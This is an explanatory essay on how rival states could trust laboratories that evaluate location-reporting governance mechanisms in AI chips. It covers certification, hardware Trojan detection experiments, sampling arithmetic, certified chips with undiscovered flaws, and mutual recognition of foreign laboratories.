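# Trust in Security Evaluators When Chip Makers, Laboratories and Verifying States Are Rivals

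## Evaluators, certificates and the two claims rivals need checked

Security evaluation is the technical examination of a product against stated security requirements. Banks, border agencies and telephone companies rely on it when they buy payment cards, passport chips and network equipment, since few of them could examine these products themselves. Researchers and legislators have now proposed a new kind of product to evaluate, which is a feature in an AI chip (a processor that trains and runs large AI models), or a device beside the chip, that reports or limits how people use the chip. This is called a governance mechanism, or a "hardware-enabled mechanism" in many papers. It could help the United States enforce its export controls, which since 2022 have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, or help states check one another's compliance with a treaty on AI. For both uses,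 somebody has to vouch that the mechanism works and does no hidden harm, but the organisations with the skill to do so usually belong to one of the rival states or depend on it.

### A chip that reports its location

Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California, TSMC fabricates it in Taiwan, and a company in China installs it in its data centre. Suppose also that American officials have licensed the sale on condition that the chip stays in one region, and that the chip carries a mechanism to prove it has stayed there. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, name Nvidia for design and TSMC for fabrication among the few companies that hold most of the supply chain. The example is hypothetical for now. Washington still allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making those sales,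 according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The best-developed way to check a chip's location remotely is to time a signal. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described the method to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the chip has to prove its identity in the answer, using a secret cryptographic key inside the processor. If the round trip takes time *t* and *c* is the speed of light, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away. An answer after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower.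 The chip's owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner.

So physics protects the timing but not the key. If an engineer in the data centre can copy the key out of the chip, an ordinary computer near the landmark can answer in the chip's place while the chip is moved elsewhere. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that commercial mechanisms of this kind are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. Before American officials can rely on the timing, someone has to examine the chip and tell them that the key will stay inside.

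Several parties might offer to evaluate a chip, but each could gain from a false verdict, whether by passing a bad chip or failing a good one.

| Who might vouch | What a false verdict could gain | What exposure would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sales in China and export licences in the United States | Customers' trust everywhere; penalties under export law |
| TSMC | Concealment of a fault or a malicious change in its factory | Its business with the many designers who share that factory |
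| The Chinese data centre | Freedom to move or resell the chip | Its supply of further chips |
| An American government agency | A hidden channel into Chinese computing | Foreign markets for American chips |
| A Chinese government body | By failing a good chip, sales for Chinese chip makers; by passing a location check it can defeat, untraceable chips | Access to better American chips; belief in its later verdicts |
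| A commercial laboratory that Nvidia pays | The fee and the next contract | Its accreditation |
| A laboratory in a third country | Favour with the power its government depends on | Its standing with the other power |

Nvidia already vouches for its own products. When it announced its fleet-monitoring software in December 2025, it wrote that its GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors (hidden functions that give someone access to a product or control over it). The finished software, Fleet Intelligence, checks the integrity of each GPU through Nvidia's own Remote Attestation Service. Such a check can show a customer that the chip matches what Nvidia approved, but no service that Nvidia runs can settle whether Nvidia approved something harmful.

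The purpose of the software has also changed. Nvidia introduced it as an optional tool for spotting overheating and faulty parts. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require cloud providers outside the United States that specialise in AI computing to use the tool against smuggling. A foreign customer who examined the code in 2025 and correctly judged it a harmless maintenance aid would not have foreseen this use.

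Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, and other commentators in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) expected that a confirmed backdoor would badly damage Nvidia's business worldwide. The threat of such damage deters lying only to the extent that exposure is likely. If a company would gain *g* from a false statement and lose *L* if exposed, and exposure has probability *p*, it expects to gain from lying whenever *g* is greater than *pL*. For Nvidia, *L* is enormous, but *p* may be very small because tests on finished chips can easily miss a hardware Trojan, a malicious change made to a chip's circuits during design or manufacture.

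There is also some evidence that the industry's public statements about these mechanisms follow its interests. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called compulsory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the tracking bill, that they could do it. This is Foster's account of a conversation, with nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

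### From requirements to certificate

Outside the chip dispute, the usual remedy for manufacturers' self-interested claims is certification, in which a certification body formally states, based on an evaluation, that a product meets its requirements.

A standards committee or a government agency usually writes the requirements first. The manufacturer then hires a laboratory and gives it samples and documents. The laboratory evaluates the product and writes a report. The certification body, which may be a government agency or a private firm, reviews the report and issues the certificate. An accreditor assesses whether the laboratory and the certification body are competent and impartial enough for the work. The international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025, and the standard for bodies that certify products is ISO/IEC 17065. The relying party is the buyer or regulator who acts on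 the certificate, often without having seen the full report.

The manufacturer pays the laboratory and usually the certification body, and those two pay the accreditor. The relying party, who has most at stake in the verdict, normally pays none of them. Laboratories therefore get their income from the companies whose products they judge, an arrangement that many critics blamed for inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Accreditation counters the incentive to be lenient, because a laboratory that loses it loses most of its customers.

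Accreditation works tolerably well among companies in one country. It works less well between rival states because accreditors generally owe their authority to a national government. An American certificate depends on a laboratory, an accreditor and ultimately the US government, just as a Chinese one ultimately depends on the Chinese government. Another layer of checking adds little for a relying party who distrusts the government at the top.

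For AI chips, even the requirements are at an early stage. Feldgoise and his colleagues at CSET propose that a method of verifying a chip's location must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they compared five categories of method, including video inspections and inventory software, and judged that only physical inspections and signal timing currently meet all four criteria. An American regulator could base a certificate on these criteria, but they cover only how well a method locates chips, so a Chinese buyer could not learn from the certificate what else the chip does.

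### The function claim and the harmlessness claim

Rivals need two claims about a mechanism checked. The function claim is that the mechanism does what its makers say it does and that nobody can secretly defeat it. The harmlessness claim is that it does nothing else, such as spying on the chip's owner or shutting the chip down. The verifying state, which wants proof of compliance, needs the function claim checked. The host state, whose chips or facilities the mechanism checks, needs the harmlessness claim checked. In the example, the United States is the verifying state and China is the host state.

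If the function claim is false, the United States is harmed and China loses nothing. The chip could be in a military laboratory while the landmark server goes on receiving correct answers, and American officials would be worse off than with no mechanism at all, because they would have relied on it when licensing sales. If the harmlessness claim is false, China is harmed, because its companies would have built services on hardware that a foreign government can watch or switch off, and American agencies might be content with that.

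A product can work as claimed and still harm its user. CNAS gives the example of the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in back door that let government officials read private data. A laboratory could have confirmed that Clipper encrypted telephone calls, and the back door would still have been there. CNAS contrasts Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones, which restricts what software a device will run and which CNAS considers reliable and respectful of privacy. Both are hardware mechanisms that constrain or expose the user, so a buyer cannot tell from the type of mechanism whether a product is harmless.

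The fear of remote shutdown also has some basis. O'Gara and colleagues, who favour research on these mechanisms, mention that reliable location reports could be combined with deactivating chips in countries under export controls.

Some design choices strengthen one claim and weaken the other. CNAS describes a licensing mechanism under which a chip stops working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence. It counts the need for owners to keep updating their chips as an advantage, because the manufacturer could then fix new security flaws remotely. This supports the function claim for the verifying state, but it exposes the host state to a permanent channel through which an American company can change what the chip does after the laboratory has evaluated it.

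An American laboratory's certificate that the key cannot be extracted might therefore satisfy Washington without addressing Beijing's concern about a hidden shutdown command. A Chinese laboratory's finding that there is no such command might satisfy Beijing, but Washington would learn nothing from it about the key and might worry that the laboratory had discovered how to extract it.

### Competence, honesty and confidentiality

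A relying party has to believe that an evaluator is competent, that it is honest, and that it will keep what it sees secret. Each belief needs its own evidence, because a skilled laboratory that reports truthfully could still leak what it learns.

Competence is a laboratory's ability to find a fault if there is one. It is the easiest of the three to demonstrate to a rival, because the rival can plant faults in sample chips and count how many the laboratory finds. Honesty is the willingness to report what it finds. Between rival states, a long record of accurate reports is only weak evidence of honesty, because a government might leave a laboratory alone for years and interfere in the one case that matters. Accreditation is relevant to both competence and honesty, but an accreditor can inspect equipment and staff qualifications far more easily than it can rule out a future instruction from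 a ministry.

Confidentiality matters because an evaluator sees things that other people want. To examine the location check properly, it may need Nvidia's circuit designs. If it works on chips in use, it may get close to the data centre's models and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for confidential verification mainly to prevent their theft. If the evaluator discovers a way to extract the key, it holds a secret worth far more to the Chinese government than Nvidia's fee is to the laboratory. A leak of any of this may never be discovered, whereas someone else may catch a wrong verdict by repeating the test.

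The experience that makes an evaluator competent can also make a rival distrust it. CNAS recommends that government-funded research on these mechanisms draw on the American intelligence community's expertise in defending hardware against sophisticated attacks. This is sensible on grounds of competence, since few others have comparable experience. But the involvement of American intelligence agencies would give Beijing a reason to disregard the result.

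### Who must accept what

How much of this matters depends on who can refuse, which differs across at least three settings: an export control that one state imposes, a treaty that both have agreed to, and a buyer state's security review of its imports.

Under an export control, the controlling state alone decides whether the function claim is good enough. According to Faisal, the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the advanced AI chips they export, either by following each chip's location or by monitoring stocks. The bill moved closer to passage on 3 December 2026, when the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for a group of chip bills, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted. Faisal writes that the chairman's approval was the last the bills needed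 to join the annual defence bill.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in the House in June, shows how such a law can allocate trust, though the final text may differ. The Secretary of Commerce could accept on-site audits, signal timing through a trusted landmark server, or periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for. Those statements would have to come from a company headquartered in the United States, a subsidiary of such a company, or another entity the Secretary finds reliable. The amendment does not require an independent laboratory to certify anything. It places duties on chip designers but exempts companies that only fabricate chips, so TSMC would not have to provide any assurance about its own part of the work.

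Huizenga's text partly addresses the harmlessness claim. The Secretary must study whether possible enhancements would introduce new vulnerabilities, and nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch. But the section does not forbid Nvidia to build one, and an American official judges the vulnerabilities. The host state's acceptance has no legal role. Foreign customers can refuse to buy, but many will accept whatever gets them chips. A sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helps win approval, "by all means, we're going to do it". His answer is evidence of how much his customers want the chips, not that anyone has checked the software.

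A treaty is more demanding, because either state can stay out. Each would probably be both a verifying state and a host state, with its rival's mechanisms in its data centres, so both would have to accept both claims. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of mechanisms inside AI chips. One alternative they discuss is a separate device, vetted by both sides, that intercepts data passing between chips and checks it against the host state's declarations. They also suggest that if a mechanism can enforce rules as well as report, several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Much of this equipment does not exist yet, and they expect that states could get around the technical methods until research has advanced considerably. Arms control negotiators have faced the same two demands. They call the host's assurance "certification", a narrower use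 of the word than the commercial one, and the inspector's assurance "authentication".

In a buyer state's security review, only the harmlessness claim counts, and the buyer state decides whether to accept it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company designed for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting material. In a fuller statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator cited China's cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws. As grounds for suspicion, it pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature.

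The regulator published no technical finding with this, so the episode is poor evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. It does show how an export control can provoke a security review. The more convincingly American officials and researchers argue that a chip can report its location, the more reason a Chinese regulator has to treat that chip as a tracking device. Under a treaty, the host state would have agreed to the location reports, and a chip would count as harmless if it did nothing beyond them. China has not agreed to such reports under American export controls, and may see the reports themselves as the harm. The chip in the example would face both procedures at once. The Commerce Department would have to accept that it reports its location reliably, and the Cyberspace Administration would have to accept that this is no danger to Chinese users.

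## What a laboratory can establish about a chip whose maker is distrusted

Both agencies would depend on examiners who had taken such a chip apart, and what the examiners could establish depends on which company is under suspicion. If the factory tampered with the chip, it differs from the design, and examiners can search for the difference. If the designer put in a backdoor, the chip matches the design, so comparing the two would not reveal it.

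### Disclosure, matching, testing and repair

Baker and colleagues set out four steps for securing equipment from suppliers that the verifying state distrusts. The designer discloses the design, a laboratory checks that the finished product matches it, experts test the design for flaws, and someone fixes any flaws they find. The steps apply to both software and hardware, but they are harder to carry out for hardware.

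Engineers write a chip design in a hardware description language, which resembles program code. Software turns this into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, and then into a layout, the geometric pattern that the factory prints in silicon. A laboratory needs the layout to compare with the chip, and the code and netlist to understand what the circuits are for. These files are among Nvidia's most valuable secrets, and it would hardly want to give them to a laboratory that Beijing trusts. Baker and colleagues suggest using open-source components, or technology that lets examiners analyse a design without being able to copy it. They admit that such technology is only as safe as the hardware it runs on, which somebody has to trust already. They also mention reports that thieves have taken much of the leading AI chip designs, so disclosure may harm the owners less than it seems.

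To match a chip to its disclosed design, the laboratory compares the physical chip with the disclosed layout, and the layout with the disclosed netlist. It could make the second comparison by rerunning the designer's software, but that software can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design and may not produce the same layout twice. The laboratory could instead work backwards from the chip, as companies already do when they investigate manufacturing failures or suspect that a competitor has copied them.

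Repair is the weakest step for hardware, because nobody can rewire a chip in a data centre the way a software company can patch its code. Manufacturers often burn even the first start-up code permanently into the chip. If the laboratory finds a flaw in the circuits or in this code, the options Baker and colleagues list are to stop using the chip, revoke its cryptographic keys, or verify compliance in some other way.

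### Reading a circuit from silicon

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and divided the route from chip to netlist into five stages. Technicians first remove the package, usually by dissolving the plastic in acid. They often sacrifice one chip, cutting through it to learn each layer's thickness and composition. Then, in a process called delayering, they remove the layers one at a time with abrasives, chemicals or ion beams.

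Analysts scan each exposed layer with an electron microscope, which can show features far too small for a light microscope. Each image covers only a tiny area, so software stitches thousands of them into a picture of the layer and then aligns the layers. Image recognition marks the wires, the transistors and the vias, the vertical connections between layers. In the last stage, circuit extraction, software traces the connections, identifies the gate that each group of transistors forms, and writes a netlist of the gates and their connections. Analysts still have to work out what the circuit does.

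An error at one stage carries over into the next. A speck of dust can hide a wire, uneven polishing can destroy part of a layer, and either can put a false connection into the netlist. Perfect results therefore require several samples of the same chip, and Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct the software's output by hand.

The reviewers also tried to repeat other researchers' work. Of the 187 papers, 30 came with published tools or data, and the reviewers could reproduce the main results of seven. Most failures came from missing files, so the original findings may well be right. But a state asked to accept a rival's finding would want to repeat it, and it could not do so for most of this literature.

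### Experiments with altered circuits

Examiners who have a layout they trust can look for a hardware Trojan by comparing the chip with that layout, without reconstructing the whole circuit. Researchers have tested how well this works by playing both attacker and defender.

One of the most cited attacks left the wiring untouched and changed the doping, the impurities added to silicon to determine how each region conducts. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues changed the doping of a few transistors so that parts of a circuit always gave the same output. They applied this to a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make cryptographic keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can guess the keys. The change reduced the strength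 of the output from 128 bits to any number *n* the attacker chose. With *n* = 32, the attacker would have about four billion possibilities to try instead of 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

The altered generator still passed its built-in self-test and a standard set of statistical tests from NIST, the American standards agency. Becker and colleagues argued that microscopes would not reveal the change either, because every wire was in its proper place.

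They were wrong about what microscopes can show. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, examined a chip that used the same principle to make copying harder. They removed its layers down to the contacts just above the transistors and could distinguish all four combinations of doping in electron microscope images. This took more work, because this layer can require up to 16 times as many images as a layer of metal wiring. In the journal version, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (2015), they estimated 77 images for one encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, still describes doping Trojans as nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy. That understates what a microscope can show, though it may be fair about what is practical across a whole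 modern chip.

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the most realistic detection experiment, which used four real research chips, each from a different manufacturing generation. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the team could not alter finished chips, so the designer changed the design files after the chips were made, which made the honest chips look altered. The examiners did not know what he had changed or where.

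He made ten changes per chip, all to standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which engineers assemble digital circuits. Four changes amounted to an extra working cell where the design had only filler, and six to the replacement of one working cell by another. The examiners ground and etched each chip from the back, photographed its lowest layer, and had software compare every cell with others of the same declared type. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

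| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three replacements on the newest chip. They hoped a cleaner room, a better microscope and better software would let them detect such replacements.

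Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images to test that hope. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove noise, then compared every pair of types that had the same width but different functions. Most pairs were easy to tell apart, and their new method found all the changes in the original test, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. But five pairs at 28 nanometres, one at 40 and one at 90 had identical visible patterns. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives the opposite output from the other.

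Puschner's red team had placed its changes at random. A knowledgeable attacker would swap cells that look identical in the images, and better analysis of these images would not reveal the swap. Dorschel and colleagues showed in theory that swapping a handful of such cells in a small processor could disable the check that keeps ordinary programs out of protected memory. Imaging that reveals doping might distinguish some of the pairs, but they expect it to be expensive across a whole chip. They suggest a cheaper remedy, which is for the designer to avoid indistinguishable cells. This would only slightly increase the chip's area or reduce its speed. A certification body could require it, and it would be one of the few things a chip maker could do to make a foreign laboratory's verdict more believable.

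Hardening a chip's design against Trojans also has limits. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers in four teams tried to harden layouts of the 7-nanometre generation while three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

### Scaling up to an AI chip

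AI chips are newer and far larger than the chips in these experiments. Puschner's team needed 36 hours to photograph 0.96 square millimetres of one layer of the 28-nanometre chip. The processor in Nvidia's H200 measures about 814 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph one layer, and it would take even longer in practice because the finer features would require more images.

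A well-funded laboratory could go much faster. Baker and colleagues point out that it could strip many copies of the chip to different depths and scan all the layers at once, work on several samples of each layer, and use many electron beams. This would require more machines and destroy more chips. The laboratory could also examine only the part that matters most, such as the security module that holds the location key. If that part covered one square millimetre, each layer would take about a day and a half by the calculation above. But Baker and colleagues warn that a sound security module might be a decoy that does not control the rest of the chip. The laboratory would therefore have to trace the module's connections outwards, which would add to the work.

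Published research gives little idea of how well any of this works on current chips. Karadağ and colleagues reviewed papers on reading chips and could chart the manufacturing generation for 40 of them, while 39 did not disclose it. Most of the 40 deal with generations introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four deal with FinFETs, the upright transistors found in chips like the H200, and none with the newer type that is now replacing them. The review excluded papers in languages other than English, so it would have missed work published in Chinese. Government laboratories may be well ahead of the published research, since Karadağ and colleagues write that the expense of the equipment concentrates practical use in national security work. But a laboratory that can read the newest chips has to reveal that it can before a rival will believe its report.

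X-rays may eventually let laboratories examine a chip without destroying it. In *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, Fattaruso describes a three-dimensional image with a resolution of 4 nanometres. It took 40 hours of data, which could in theory fall to one hour. The method needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, and the image covered a tiny volume. According to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), commercial X-ray machines that fit in a laboratory typically resolve 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, which is much too coarse to show individual transistors. If the method matures, rivals could examine the same chip one after the other instead of relying on each other's reports of what was on it.

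### How many chips to examine

A full examination currently leaves a chip unusable, so a laboratory has to infer the state of the remaining chips from a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol. The supplier delivers more chips than the buyer needs, without knowing which ones the buyer will pick at random for destruction.

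Suppose somebody has altered a share *f* of the chips, and an examination of an altered chip reveals the alteration with probability *d*. Each randomly chosen chip then exposes the tampering with probability *fd*. The chance that *n* chips expose it at least once is

1 − (1 − *fd*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If examinations are perfect (*d* = 1) and 5% of the chips are altered, 60 samples give about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If 1% are altered, the same chance requires 299 samples. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires about 3/(*fd*) samples, where *f* is the fraction of chips altered, so halving *d* doubles the number. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, 299 samples would cost about $9 million, excluding the cost of examining them. This is a lot for a laboratory but small compared with the price of a large AI data centre.

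Sampling supports the function claim better than the harmlessness claim. To gain much from defeating location checks, a host state would have to tamper with many chips, and sampling is good at detecting widespread tampering. A spy might need to tamper with only a few. If ten chips in a delivery of 10,000 contained a backdoor, the buyer would have to destroy about 2,600 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. But altering only ten chips would be difficult, because a factory prints whole batches from one set of patterns. The spy would need a separate production run, or somebody who could swap chips in transit.

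The formula holds only if each examination is an independent chance to find the alteration. Suppose every chip has the alteration, so *f* = 1. If examiners miss it half the time because of dust and blurred images, examining five chips will expose it with a probability of about 97%. But if they miss it because the altered cell looks exactly like the proper one, then *d* = 0, and the probability of finding it is zero however many chips they examine.

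A laboratory usually does not know whether its method can reveal the kind of alteration an attacker chose. Suppose the probability that it can is *s*, and that the method then works perfectly. If a fraction *f* of the chips are altered and the laboratory examines *n* of them, the chance of detection is *s*[1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>], which cannot exceed *s*. With *s* = 0.5 and 5% of the chips altered, 60 samples give a 48% chance, and further samples can add only about two percentage points. The money for those samples would be better spent on a different method of examination.

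### When the designer is the suspect

All of this assumes that the examiners have a trustworthy layout to compare with the chip. Puschner's and Dorschel's teams state this assumption, and Baker and colleagues note that it is common in hardware security research. It suits an American company worried about a foreign factory, but not the Cyberspace Administration, which suspects Nvidia and the American government. If Nvidia had drawn a backdoor into the layout, TSMC could manufacture the design faithfully and a laboratory could confirm that every cell was in place, but every chip would still contain the backdoor.

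The laboratory would then have to show that the design itself contains nothing harmful. Running the chip and watching its behavior is a poor way to show this, because a hidden function might respond only to one secret 128-bit value. A tester who tried a billion values a second would need about 10<sup>22</sup> years to try them all. Becker and colleagues add that engineers choose test cases to exercise the circuits they know about, so the tests do not target undeclared circuits.

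Another technique compares a suspect chip's power consumption with that of a chip known to be good. Becker and colleagues put its detection limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole circuit. At that limit, a Trojan of several million transistors could go undetected in a processor with 80 billion, like Nvidia's H200. When the designer is the suspect, the laboratory also has no chip known to be good to use for the comparison.

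Experts can also read the design and try to attack it, or use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a circuit has a stated property, for instance that no sequence of inputs makes the location key appear at an output. For a small security module, this can give better assurance than any amount of testing. Anything larger takes a great deal of skilled work, though Baker and colleagues expect AI to make it cheaper. A proof covers only the properties somebody thought to state, and it applies to a mathematical model of the circuit, so a key can still leak through something the model leaves out, such as small variations in power use.

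A dishonest designer also keeps some powers after the evaluation ends. Nvidia normally signs the firmware (low-level software built into a device) that its chips will accept. Under a treaty, the parties would need a way to revoke that authority, or Nvidia could replace what the laboratory had approved. Firmware also helps check itself when a chip starts up, so malicious firmware could falsely report that nothing is wrong. To rule this out, Baker and colleagues think examiners may have to delayer (strip layer by layer) and scan the memory that holds the first code the chip runs. Examiners would also have to check the advertised performance, since a chip faster than its specification could do undeclared work.

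Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever complete such a list. He quotes a review of electronics for nuclear treaty verification, which found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He advises researchers to give up on making complex chips trusted by both rivals, and to have each side's own devices check the other's results. His pessimism seems right for AI processors, but less clearly right for very small circuits, because experts can examine every gate and prove a good deal about them.

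### Certified chips with undiscovered flaws

Makers of security chips for passports, bank cards and login tokens submit their designs to laboratories, often under the Common Criteria, an international framework for security evaluation. The evaluators see confidential documents, know how attackers work and have no rival government to contend with, but they still miss serious flaws.

In 2017 Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, published an attack called ROCA. It broke RSA keys generated by a software library from the German chip maker Infineon. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and it is safe as long as nobody can work out what they are. Infineon's library saved time by choosing only primes *p* of the form

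*p* = *kM* + (65537<sup>*a*</sup> mod *M*),

where *M* is the product of many small primes. Far fewer primes have this form than an attacker would otherwise have to consider. The researchers estimated that finding the primes behind a 2,048-bit key would take at most about 140 years of work for one processor core, which anyone could rent and spread over many machines for tens of thousands of dollars. Chips with this library held Common Criteria certificates. Estonia had put them in roughly three quarters of a million identity cards and had to block the cards' digital functions until their holders updated them.

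Nemec's group had no access to the chips' design. They noticed the pattern by studying large numbers of keys the chips had produced, which any evaluator could have done.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published in 2024, also affected Infineon's chips. One step in producing a digital signature took slightly longer for some secret values than for others. Roche could work out the secret key by recording the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which required a few minutes of physical access to an opened device and about €10,000 of equipment. He demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a popular login token. According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest Common Criteria levels. Owners of affected YubiKeys could not repair them because the firmware does not accept updates.

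If each of those 80 evaluations had had an independent 5% chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2%. More likely, the evaluators shared a blind spot. Laboratories follow similar guidance on which attacks to try and build on earlier reports when they evaluate a new version of a chip. A rival therefore could not treat 80 certificates as 80 separate pieces of evidence, and the same caution applies to proposals for combining several laboratories' verdicts.

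There is no sign that Infineon introduced either flaw on purpose. This lack of evidence does little to reassure a suspicious state, because a designer who wanted a backdoor could disguise it as a similar mistake and, if anyone found it, apologise and publish a fix.

### What a pass and a fail tell a rival

Suppose Beijing puts the probability that a chip contains a backdoor at *b*. Suppose also that a laboratory would find an existing backdoor with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If the chip passes, the probability of a backdoor falls to

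*b*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *bd*).

If the probability of a backdoor, *b*, starts at 20%, a pass from a laboratory that would find nine backdoors in ten lowers it to about 2%. A pass from a laboratory that would find only three in ten lowers it to 15%. The result is also 15% if Beijing uses the better laboratory but thinks there is only one chance in three that it would report a backdoor it found, because the effective *d*, the chance that a backdoor is both found and reported, is again 0.3. Better microscopes therefore do little to reassure a state that doubts the laboratory's honesty, and trust in its honesty does little to make up for a method that cannot reveal the flaw.

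A pass is therefore most informative when the claim is narrow. For example, a laboratory can support the claim that "these 60 randomly chosen chips match the disclosed layout, as far as this microscope can show." That gives a rival considerable evidence about TSMC, which manufactured the chips, but very little about Nvidia, which designed them.

A fail can be much more persuasive than a pass, because others can check it without trusting whoever found it. An engineer who has extracted a location key can prove it by using the key to answer a landmark server from an ordinary laptop. An examiner who finds an undeclared circuit can publish its coordinates, and anyone with another chip from the same batch can look for it there. The Cyberspace Administration offered no such evidence when it questioned Nvidia about the H20. If only a few chips are altered, the evidence is weaker, because the laboratory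 may have destroyed its only altered chip while examining it.

A mismatch between a chip and its layout needs investigation before a laboratory can fail the chip. Puschner's software flagged 517 unaltered cells along with the 37 altered ones, and debris or dust caused 161 of those false alarms. Even when a defect is real, its cause still has to be established. Cankaya worries that a cheat could pass off tampering as malfunction, and that a verifying state that treats every malfunction as cheating would soon wreck the agreement. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on how to investigate an anomaly and decide whether it resulted from error or malice.

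Rivals could use an evaluator they distrust, provided it gains from finding faults and has to show its evidence. A Chinese laboratory looking for a shutdown command in an American chip fits this description, since it would have a strong reason to publish what it found. But if the same laboratory learned how to extract the location key, it could approve the chip and give the method to its government.

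## How states recognise foreign laboratories, and how the United States and China withdrew recognition

Governments accepted foreign laboratories' work long before anyone proposed governance mechanisms for AI chips. Under mutual recognition, states accept each other's test results or certificates, so a Canadian firewall maker, for example, can avoid paying for a new evaluation in each participating country where it sells. The main mutual recognition arrangement for security products has 36 members, not including China. For radio equipment, the United States accepted test results from laboratories in China for about ten years without such an agreement. It began to withdraw this recognition in 2025, and China retaliated in 2026.

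### The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement

The arrangement takes its name from the Common Criteria, the evaluation framework behind the certificates on Infineon's chips. Agencies from 13 countries took part in the version published in Common Criteria (2000), and its 2014 successor keeps the same basic structure. Only government bodies can be members. A certificate-authorising member sponsors a certification body in its own country and authorises that body's certificates. Certificate-consuming members recognise these certificates but issue none of their own.

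A new certification body needs the unanimous consent of the existing members. Before consenting, they carry out a "shadow certification", in which experts from other countries follow the candidate's work on a real product. Members should then reassess each body about every five years. The certification body has to monitor its laboratories' evaluations and make sure that the laboratories work impartially, apply the criteria consistently and keep manufacturers' secrets.

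Foreign experts see a certification body at work, so they learn more than they would from an accreditor's certificate. But like an accreditor, they learn mostly about the body's competence, and little about what it would do on its own government's orders. In ordinary cases, the other members see much less than these visitors do. The laboratory sends its full technical report to the certification body, but the other members usually rely on a public summary, because nobody may pass on a company's secrets without the company's written consent.

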